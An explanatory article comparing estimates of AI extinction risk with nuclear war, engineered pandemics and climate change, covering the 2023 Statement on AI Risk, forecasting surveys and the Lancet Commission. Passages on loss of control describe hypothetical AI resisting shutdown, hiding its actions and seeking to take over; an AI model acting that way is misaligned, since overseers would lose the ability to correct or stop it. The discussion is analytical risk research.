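# AI extinction risk among other global catastrophes, and how AI changes the handling of nuclear, biological and climate risks

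## What does it mean to put AI on a list of global catastrophes?

A global catastrophe is an event that does severe harm across the world, such as a large nuclear war or a pandemic far worse than COVID-19. Governments and researchers who prepare for such events usually work from a list, which may also include climate change, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Many of these lists now include artificial intelligence (AI). AI is a possible danger in its own right, but unlike an asteroid, it may also change, for better or worse, whether two nuclear powers trust each other and how easily someone can make a virus.

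Whether AI belongs on a list of global catastrophes was a mostly academic question while AI systems could do little. *Converging Risks*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in May 2026, described leading systems that could, though unevenly, write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help users plan operations with many steps. Progress since then has been fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. According to Live Science, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, after about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

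The Federation of American Scientists sorts expectations about AI into three camps. The "mirage" camp thinks AI is overhyped and worries about fraud, wasted capital and distracted policymakers. The "normal technology" camp expects AI, like steam or electricity, to be powerful, slow to spread and manageable with effort. The "autonomous power" camp expects systems that may come to exceed human abilities and escape human control. Much of the dispute over AI's place on a list of global catastrophes comes from this disagreement about what kind of thing AI is.

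### Catastrophe, extinction and existential risk

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that does severe harm worldwide. Writers often put the threshold at a tenth of humanity, though they differ on what to count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets it at affecting about 10% of the world's people, which is a lower bar than killing them, and calls a risk "catastrophic" only if recovery remains possible. A nuclear war that killed billions through famine but left survivors able to rebuild would clearly qualify.

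Extinction risk is the chance that no humans survive, and killing everyone is much harder than it sounds. In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, writes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An extinction scenario therefore has to reach everyone, such as several engineered pathogens spreading at once, followed by some means of getting to the communities that had isolated themselves.

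Existential risk is wider than extinction risk because it also includes any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Grey and Segerie include a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, even though most people might survive it. The US Congress adopted a narrower definition in the U.S. Code, where "existential risk" means only "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A permanent dictatorship that ruled through AI would therefore count as an existential catastrophe for Grey and Segerie but not under American law. Two people who quote very different figures for AI's "existential risk" may be measuring different things.

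### How AI might cause a catastrophe

Barnett and Scher (2025) name four main routes in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. This can happen without malice, because a system that plans far better than its overseers has a reason to keep them from switching it off if its goal differs somewhat from what they intended. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) in the near term.

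Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Grey and Segerie argue that one motivated person with AI help might do what used to take a team of experts and a great deal of money.

The prospect of military advantage from AI could lead to war between states. A government that expects a rival's AI project to upset the balance of power has a motive to sabotage it, and the rival would then have a motive to retaliate.

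Concentration of power is the possibility that a small group uses AI to seize control and keep it. Rulers have always needed other people to work, fight and administer for them. 80,000 Hours points out in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that with a vast AI workforce, they would need far fewer. They would then have less reason to serve everyone else's interests. Barnett and Scher call their version of this danger authoritarian "lock-in", in which a harmful order becomes permanent.

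Grey and Segerie instead sort the risks by cause. One of their categories is "systemic" risk, in which no single AI system misbehaves but people gradually lose the ability to run their own affairs, through dependence on machines, mass unemployment or public debate in which nobody can tell what is true. They concede that many real cases would mix several causes.

Two of the four routes involve dangers already on the list. If a terrorist group releases a virus that AI helped design, the result is a pandemic. If two nuclear states fight over an AI project, the result may be a nuclear war. Loss of control is the danger with no older counterpart on the list, and it is what people usually mean by extinction from AI.

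### The 2023 statement

The best-known attempt to place AI among other global catastrophes is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, announced on 30 May 2023. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside ...", such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed the statement. So did the heads of the companies building the most advanced systems, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Chinese signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. People who had spent their careers on the other dangers also signed, including the climate writer Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former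 UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed.

The organisers deliberately kept the text short. In a preamble, they explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts took those risks seriously. The sentence gives no probability, date or remedy, so people with very different views could easily sign it. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what else the signatory believed.

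The signatories used the word "alongside" to place extinction from AI among the dangers that governments should treat as global priorities. They did not claim that it is as likely as a nuclear war, or that it should come before pandemics in a budget. The sentence mentions extinction only in connection with AI. Pandemics and nuclear war appear as "societal-scale risks", a phrase that leaves open whether either could kill everyone. The sentence also does not address whether AI might make those two risks worse.

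Readers and even the organisers soon took the sentence to claim more than it said. The press release's headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and in the release the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing nuclear risk. TheWrap, in *AI Leaders Warn*, reported that the signatories wanted AI taken "just as seriously" as a pandemic or nuclear war. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, repeated the sentence in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2023. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study of states' duty to regulate AI, cites the speech as one sign of political concern.

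### Five answers

The signatories left open how AI relates to its neighbours on the list. People give five main answers, and some give more than one.

Many official bodies treat AI as one of several global catastrophic risks. When Congress ordered an assessment of such risks in 2022, the examples it wrote into the U.S. Code were severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden changes to the climate and threats from "emerging technologies". RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) covers the same hazards but replaces "emerging technologies" with AI. The case for a common list is that these dangers interact and call for similar preparation. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, an article in BMJ Global Health, describes them as "a unified class of problems" and argues that closer work between public health and existential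 risk studies would strengthen health systems and general preparedness. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report with Chinese and British co-leads, also looks for lessons about AI in the multilateral governance of other sectors.

Others put AI first. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, calls the challenges of advanced AI "the most pressing problems facing humanity today". It ranks problems by their scale, how few people work on them and how solvable they are. In January 2026 its list, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced it, began with power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on their book's website. They write that investors are pouring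 tens of billions of dollars into AI but not into superviruses, and that AI brings wealth and power right up to some unknown threshold and then kills everyone. They think superintelligence is "uniquely pressing", though they do not want people to ignore nuclear war or bioterrorism.

Another answer is that AI contributes to the other risks on the list, so listing it separately misses much of what it does. The Federation of American Scientists uses a national security formula in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence, and argues that AI may affect all three at once. It can give attackers new abilities, add opaque systems that fail in unexpected ways, and shorten the time to respond. Because the terms multiply, small changes compound. To use invented numbers, if AI made each term 20% larger, the risk would rise by about 73%, and if it made each 20% smaller, the risk would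 fall by almost half. In a briefing book on the same subject, the federation says that AI spreads quickly among states, companies and private groups, unlike nuclear weapons, which relatively few actors control. 80,000 Hours also thinks AI might affect every other issue on its list, but still ranks AI first.

The fourth answer makes good governance of AI a precondition for managing the other risks. Writers more often come close to this claim than state it outright. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, including decisions about new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies. If so, anyone who wants to control new weapons will have to keep up with AI-driven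 research. Barnett and Scher think the machinery for halting dangerous AI development would also reduce risks from terrorism and geopolitical instability. Tristan Harris, a former ethicist at Google, was talking about jobs and political backlash when he said, in an interview reported by Fortune (2026), that AI "will dominate every other issue", so his remark doesn't show that he thinks managing other risks depends on governing AI.

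Some people think the extinction risk is overstated and that other problems deserve attention first. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has called the worry "preposterous", and 80,000 Hours lists Gary Marcus, Andrew Ng and Melanie Mitchell as fellow sceptics. Vermeer defends the position in more detail. He describes pandemics and nuclear war as "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom", and with two colleagues he tried to work out how an AI could kill everyone by means of nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, but that engineered pathogens might, as might a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide. In either case, the AI would have to adopt extinction as an aim, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide its actions,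 and then keep operating without them. Vermeer does not rule this out, and he supports research on AI safety. He thinks the surest ways to lower the risk of extinction from any source are to reduce the number of nuclear weapons, limit the chemicals that heat the planet and improve surveillance for pandemics.

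## How do estimates of AI extinction risk compare with those for other catastrophes?

Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no record from which to calculate the risk, and every estimate is a judgement. Published estimates for AI range from about 0.1 per cent this century to more than 10 per cent in the next decade. Estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change are mostly lower, and people disagree about those too.

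### The main estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known set of estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI (systems whose aims conflict with human ones), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 6 from all causes together. He counted permanent collapse or oppression, as well as extinction, as existential catastrophes. Ord made the estimates by weighing evidence and arguments, without a formal model, and warned that each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three.

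*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a more systematic attempt, a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in one of the dangers. They deliberated in four stages, and the institute designed the incentives to reward accurate predictions and arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

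The two groups' final estimates still differed widely. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, while the median AI specialist said 3%. For nuclear war, superforecasters gave about 0.07% and specialists 0.55%. For engineered pathogens, they gave 0.01% and 1% respectively. The institute also asked about a lesser disaster, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Superforecasters thought nuclear war more likely than AI to cause this, at 4% compared with 2%. Specialists gave AI the higher figure, at 12% compared with 8% for nuclear war.

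The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them again about catastrophe, the lesser disaster, this time under two assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe from any cause, given rapid progress, the median expert said 15%.

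People who work on AI safety tend to give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in that field, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered all causes, not just AI, although most of them probably had AI mainly in mind.

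Some individuals are even more alarmed. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said a year earlier that there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". That could include outcomes short of extinction, so his figure isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's.

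The British public has a different view of these risks. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. After weighting the answers to match the adult population, it estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. Only 9% would name AI, compared with 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

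In October 2026, a commission convened by the medical journal The Lancet made the most recent comparison. It compared 17 threats by the years of healthy life that action against each might save, rather than by probabilities or votes.

| Who and when | Outcome and period | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics | Climate change | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, next 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% | 17% |
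| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | – | 1% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | – | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over a tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2% | 4% | 0.8% | – | 9% |
| Experts, 2022 | Over a tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% | – | 20% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026, slow AI progress | Over a tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2% | – | – | – | – |
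| AI experts, May–June 2026, rapid AI progress | Over a tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 10% | – | – | – | 15% |
| 59 AI safety and existential risk leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | – | – | – | – | 25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | over 10% | – | – | – | – |
| British adults, 2024 | Share naming it among the three likeliest causes of extinction, next 100 years | 9% | 42% | 37% (any pandemic) | 58% | – |
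| Lancet Commission, October 2026 | Avoidable loss of healthy life, 2025–2100 | 10.4 billion years (malicious use) | 9.35 billion years | – | 1.89 billion years | – |

### The Lancet Commission

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026, after three years of work. Its co-chairs are Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund. They wanted a single scale on which a health minister could compare obesity with nuclear war.

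The commission measured each threat in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which are years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. COVID-19 caused the loss of about 500 million. For each threat, the commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one from 2025 to 2100, and took the difference. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* calls this difference the "expected amenable" burden, meaning the loss that policy could still prevent. A familiar problem with a known remedy can therefore score very high, while a terrible danger that nobody can do anything about would score zero.

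The commission examined hundreds of possible threats and kept 17, each with a burden of at least a billion DALYs, equivalent to two COVID-19 pandemics. Fifteen are familiar, including smoking, air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, conventional war and naturally occurring pandemics. According to Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, the commission set apart the other two, malicious AI and nuclear war followed by famine, because they had "extinction potential". It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes, which could in theory kill everyone, because it considered them too unlikely to matter this century. It also excluded mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to estimate the danger.

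*Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (Europa Press, 2026) ranks obesity first, with 23.1 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). It gives 16.1 billion for low educational attainment, 13.8 billion for income inequality, 10.4 billion for malicious AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear war. Preventing nuclear war might also avert about 133 million deaths. Holding global warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would avert 1.89 billion DALYs. The climate figure covers only direct harms that researchers can already measure, such as extreme heat and air pollution. It omits drought, displacement and effects on mental health, so the true burden is probably larger. Adding the figures together would count some lost years several times, because the same person may be at risk from obesity, poverty and air pollution.

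According to Anderson, the commission estimated the risk of this unprecedented event from expert opinion and the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a probability of 0.4% and AI specialists gave 3%. Expected burden is probability multiplied by loss, so the result depends heavily on which percentage is used. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction would take forty healthy years from each of eight billion people, or 320 billion years in all. A 0.4% chance gives an expected burden of about 1.3 billion DALYs, less than the commission's figure for climate change, while a 3% chance gives 9.6 billion, slightly more than its figure for nuclear war. The commission's own model is more elaborate, but any model's result would still depend on the starting probability.

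The two sources also cover different categories of threat. The tournament's percentages are for extinction caused by AI in general, which includes loss of control without any malice, while the commission's threat is "malicious AI", which includes the use of AI to make biological weapons. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary by the think tank CSIS of an interview with Murray before publication, describes malicious AI as a "wildcard". That seems fair, since the number for malicious AI is based on much less evidence than the one for obesity.

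Even so, the commission's ranking suggests that extinction risks also matter to people who don't care about the very distant future. Its scale stops in 2100 and leaves out the generations that extinction would prevent, but malicious AI and nuclear war still rank above climate change, as far as the commission could measure it.

### Why the figures differ so much

The safety leaders' 25% is more than sixty times the superforecasters' 0.4%, partly because the two groups were estimating different things. The leaders' figure covers extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause. The superforecasters put extinction from any cause at 1%, so the closest comparison is 25% with 1%.

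Some of the remaining difference between estimates comes from how people treat disempowerment, since two people who expect the same events could give the February survey very different answers. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's were around.

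The time span matters too. Anderson points out that Hubinger's 10% for a decade is over three times what the specialists gave for the whole century. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, their 3% is about 0.4% per decade, which makes Hubinger's figure about twenty-five times theirs. An even spread makes sense for nuclear war, which remains possible in every year that the arsenals exist, but less sense for AI, because many people expect most of the danger to come when AI first overtakes humans. Someone who expects that to happen within ten years will put nearly all of the century's risk in that decade.

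Estimates differ widely even when people answer the same question, so wording and time span explain only part of the variation. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked both sides for the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in a relevant field, said 20%, more than 160 times the 0.12% given by the sceptical group, who were mostly superforecasters. The participants then worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

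The choice of respondents can therefore largely determine the result. People who think AI is harmless rarely work in AI safety, and a summit on existential security will invite few of them. Researchers who build AI have reasons to play down the danger, or perhaps to exaggerate the importance of their work. A survey in late 2023 asked 2,778 published AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. That is well below the safety leaders' later estimates and somewhat above the tournament specialists' 3% for extinction alone.

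Superforecasters, at least, did not choose their occupation because of AI. They earned their title on questions that were settled within months or a few years. For such questions, it usually works well to start from how often something has happened before and adjust cautiously. The best arguments for their low estimates are that people have often predicted the end of the world, that killing every human is extremely hard, and that societies react to warnings. The argument against them is that this method offers little guidance about something new. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that any cause of human extinction would have to be either very improbable on the historical record or entirely unprecedented, and concludes that the uncertainty is deep.

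There is also no practical way to check these estimates against outcomes. A weather forecaster who says "3%" every day will learn within a year or two whether that was about right. Telling from outcomes alone whether 0.4% or 3% was the better estimate for this century would take hundreds of comparable centuries, and no one would survive an extinction to record it. The tournament's organisers could check only shorter-term forecasts and hope that skill at those extends to longer-term ones.

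The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. AI was an exception. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored far higher than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. In July 2025, an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

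The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Comparisons that still use them, including the Lancet Commission's, reflect views of AI from before most people had used a chatbot. The risk figures weren't necessarily too low by the same margin, because someone can be badly wrong about how soon AI will do mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

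Experts on the 2026 panel thought a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 was about five times as likely in the rapid-progress scenario as in the slow one. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.4% estimate by five to adjust for faster progress gives 2%. This is crude, since it applies one group's ratio to another group's estimate of a different outcome, and nobody knows what pace the superforecasters were assuming. But it suggests that out-of-date views of AI explain only part of the gap between the superforecasters' estimate and the safety leaders'.

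They seem to disagree most about how much worse things would get after something went wrong. The 2026 panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. In their written reasons, some panellists argued that early disasters would frighten governments into protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Others doubted this, but both optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt. If the optimists are right, a high chance of a $100 billion disaster is consistent with a very low chance of extinction. But they are assuming that people could survive the first serious failure and learn from it.

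Public opinion is harder to interpret because small changes in method produce large changes in the answers. In 2023, YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. About 17% picked AI, nearly twice the share who later named it unprompted, while 55% picked nuclear war and 38% picked climate change, the reverse of the order Rethink Priorities found. Rethink Priorities had earlier asked Americans directly for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was about 15%, higher than almost any expert group has given, but the most common answer was around 1%. The share of people who mention a danger also doesn't measure how likely they think it is. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction but ranks three other dangers higher would leave it out when limited to three answers.

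### Which orderings hold up

A government that needed the absolute chance of extinction from AI, for example to work out how much it should spend per life saved, could conclude from these figures only that it shouldn't assume the chance is zero. Rankings are more reliable, because two people whose estimates differ tenfold for every danger can still put the dangers in the same order.

Among people who have made detailed estimates, AI ranks above nuclear war as a cause of extinction. Ord estimated that AI was a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. In the tournament, superforecasters and specialists gave estimates of each risk that differed almost eightfold, yet both groups thought AI roughly five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. There is also a physical reason for this order. Vermeer's group at RAND concluded that nuclear weapons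 would probably leave survivors. A hostile AI might seek those survivors out. The Lancet Commission's 10.4 billion against 9.35 billion adds almost no support, since the difference is tiny and the AI figure relies on the same tournament. The order holds only for those who give AI takeover some real chance. Anyone who agrees with Yann LeCun that the idea is preposterous will rank AI below nuclear war, and a survey of forecasters cannot prove them wrong.

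The ranking of human-made dangers above natural ones is the most secure, because humans have survived some 300,000 years of asteroids, eruptions and natural plagues. That would have been very unlikely if such events had a good chance of killing everyone in any given century. Ord put all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000, a thousandth of his figure for AI. The commission dropped asteroids and supervolcanoes for the same reason. The British public, who think of cosmic events far more readily than of AI, are very probably mistaken about this ranking.

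Climate change's rank depends more on the question asked than any other danger's does. It comes first in the British survey but far down in Ord's table, and the commission counted it among the major threats but estimated its burden at less than a tenth of obesity's. These results conflict less than they seem to, because warming is already killing people and will kill many more, but few researchers can describe a plausible way for it to cause human extinction.

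The ranking of AI and nuclear war is less clear for mass death short of extinction than for extinction itself. In 2022, superforecasters thought nuclear war was twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, while specialists thought AI was more likely to. In the 2026 panel, the median expert attributed about 67% of all such risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, but about 30% if it is slow. People planning for disasters on this scale therefore have no good reason to treat the ranking of the two as settled.

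Forecasters disagree most about engineered pandemics. Ord thought them more than thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, and the tournament's specialists thought them about twice as likely to cause extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear war the greater danger by a factor of seven. All three put AI above pandemics, but that agreement is weaker than it appears, because it depends on whether each forecaster would count a plague made with the help of AI as an AI risk or a pandemic risk. The 2026 panellists split on this question. Those who gave AI a large share of the total risk argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave it a small share treated the other dangers as substantial in their own right.

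## Can AI risk be separated from the other risks?

A virus that someone designs with the help of AI and then releases is both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic. A forecaster who counts it under only one of these raises the estimate for that risk and lowers the estimate for the other. Such cases are common. In September 2026, when researchers at Anthropic warned that AI might kill everyone within ten years, one of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that no other human activity was so dangerous. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that this could happen if people turned AI into a weapon or lost control of it, and the weapons it mentions are biological and chemical. Making those weapons is also a human activity, and it is already listed as a separate risk.

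### Sorting by cause or by weapon

Part of the confusion comes from the word "risk". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes that people use it for an unwanted event, for the cause of such an event and for its probability. A list of risks can therefore mix events, such as nuclear war, with causes, such as AI. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes the chain for a weapon of mass destruction made with AI. The hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of the weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. One person might classify this disaster by its hazard, as an AI risk, and another by its event, as a pandemic. Chin files it under AI, but also classes it as something that humans do on purpose. Chin admits that deciding which element is "the hazard" is partly subjective, and a biologist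 might just as well choose the pathogen.

A broader objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, and nobody ranks electricity against nuclear war. A broad category includes more risk than a narrow one. The risk from computers, for example, must be at least as large as the risk from AI, since AI runs on computers, but that is no reason to put computers at the top of the list. On this view, "nuclear war" should be compared with something equally specific, such as "an AI system seizes power", and "AI" with something like "nuclear physics". *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI), makes the related argument that it is misleadingly simple to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack.

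The objection is right about the arithmetic, but lists of global catastrophes mixed different kinds of things long before they included AI. An asteroid impact is an event, climate change is a process that lasts for centuries, and "pandemics" covers everything from a natural flu to a deliberate attack. A broad heading is still useful if one set of measures acts on much of what is under it. That may be the case for AI, though not for electricity, because only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and the same controls on a model might keep it from helping someone develop a pathogen or attack a power grid.

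An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of headings matters. Suppose five catastrophes are possible this century and at most one can happen.

| Catastrophe (invented figures) | Chance | Heading if sorted by cause | Heading if sorted by weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control by itself | 4% | AI | AI |
| AI-enabled pandemic | 3% | AI | Pandemics |
| Other pandemic | 1% | Pandemics | Pandemics |
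| AI-triggered nuclear war | 1% | AI | Nuclear war |
| Other nuclear war | 1% | Nuclear war | Nuclear war |
| **Total** | **10%** | **AI 8, pandemics 1, nuclear war 1** | **AI 4, pandemics 4, nuclear war 2** |

AI looks eight times as dangerous as pandemics when the risks are sorted by cause, but only equally dangerous when they are sorted by weapon. The total is 10% either way, because the underlying risks are the same.

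Adding estimates from people who classify risks differently can count some risks twice or leave them out. Suppose an AI specialist who sorts by cause reports 8% for AI, while specialists in the other two fields sort by weapon and report 4% for pandemics and 2% for nuclear war. The sum is 14%, but it counts AI-enabled pandemics and AI-triggered wars twice. Omissions are harder to notice. If the AI specialist leaves pandemics and wars to the others, and they leave anything involving AI to the AI specialist, the three will report 4%, 1% and 1%. Their total then omits the four percentage points of risk from AI-enabled pandemics and AI-triggered wars. If the three run government departments, perhaps nobody is working on those risks.

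Whether a pandemic engineered with AI counts as an AI risk or a pathogen risk can change a published ranking, depending on what the forecasters had in mind. Ord ranked AI above engineered pandemics, so moving every engineered pandemic to the AI heading would only widen AI's lead. The specialists in the 2022 tournament gave AI 3% and engineered pathogens 1%. If half of that 3% came from pandemics engineered with AI, and the 1% left them out, counting them under pathogens would put AI at 1.5% and pathogens at 2.5%, reversing their order. The Lancet Commission's "malicious AI" category raises the same difficulty because it includes AI-made biological weapons.

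### AI as a risk factor

Ord can measure a danger's contribution to the total risk without attributing each catastrophe to a single danger. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he said that besides dividing the total risk into separate dangers, we can ask how much the total would change if some condition were different. A risk factor is a condition that raises the total, and a security factor is one that lowers it.

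His main example is war between great powers. If someone could press a button that ruled it out, he guessed, about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century would go, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. On his total of one in six, that is about one in sixty, far more than the risk from asteroids. In symbols, if X is an existential catastrophe and F is the factor, F's contribution is

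Pr(X | F as things stand) − Pr(X | F removed).

F is a risk factor if the result is positive and a security factor if it is negative. For something like education, which Ord suggests may be a security factor, it makes more sense to compare the present with a world that has more of it.

These probabilities have to describe what would happen if somebody changed F, not what an observer could infer from F. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if Pr(X | Y) > Pr(X), then Pr(Y | X) > Pr(Y), and tentatively suggests that risks and risk factors hardly differ. The algebra is correct, but a falling barometer also makes a storm more likely in this sense, and breaking the barometer would not prevent the storm. Ord's button avoids the problem because pressing it changes one thing and lets the consequences follow. The post is right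 that something can be both a risk and a risk factor, and AI is a good example.

Applied to the invented figures, the test might go like this. Suppose AI advances no further than today:

- Loss of control falls from 4% to nothing.
- AI-enabled pandemics fall from 3% to 0.5%, because a few of the attackers manage without better AI.
- AI-triggered nuclear wars fall from 1% to 0.5%, because half of them would have started over something else.
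- Other nuclear wars stay at 1%.
- Other pandemics rise from 1% to 2%, because there is no advanced AI to spot outbreaks and design vaccines.

Removing AI lowers the total risk from 10% to 4%, so AI contributes 6 percentage points. Sorting by cause gave 8, which was too high because it ignored disasters that would have happened anyway and disasters that AI prevents. Sorting by weapon gave 4, which was too low because it ignored AI's part in plagues and wars. If attackers who lost one weapon would not turn to another, the same test gives 4 points for pandemics and 2 for nuclear war. The three contributions add up to 12 points, more than the whole risk, because, as Ord explains, the factors overlap, so removing one leaves less risk for the next removal to eliminate.

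The result depends heavily on the world chosen for comparison. Suppose the total risk would be 3% in a world with advanced but well-governed AI, slightly below the 4% without advanced AI, because such systems would also help to prevent disease. Bad governance of AI then adds 7 points, more than the 6 points found by comparing with a world without advanced AI. The 7-point figure is more useful to a government deciding whether to regulate AI, since it probably can't stop AI from advancing everywhere.

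Few estimates of this kind exist, and they tend to leave out whatever is hardest to estimate. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher poppinfresh, broke Ord's example into three parts. Tension between great powers can worsen other dangers even without a war, a war can cause a catastrophe directly, and a war can leave the survivors too weak to withstand the next disaster. The paper put the chance of an existential disaster from such a war before 2100 at 1% to 2%, in line with Ord's guess, but left tension out of the model. It was unclear whether tension raises or lowers the risk overall, since rivals develop defences as well as weapons, and countries that go their own way are less likely to all make the same mistake.

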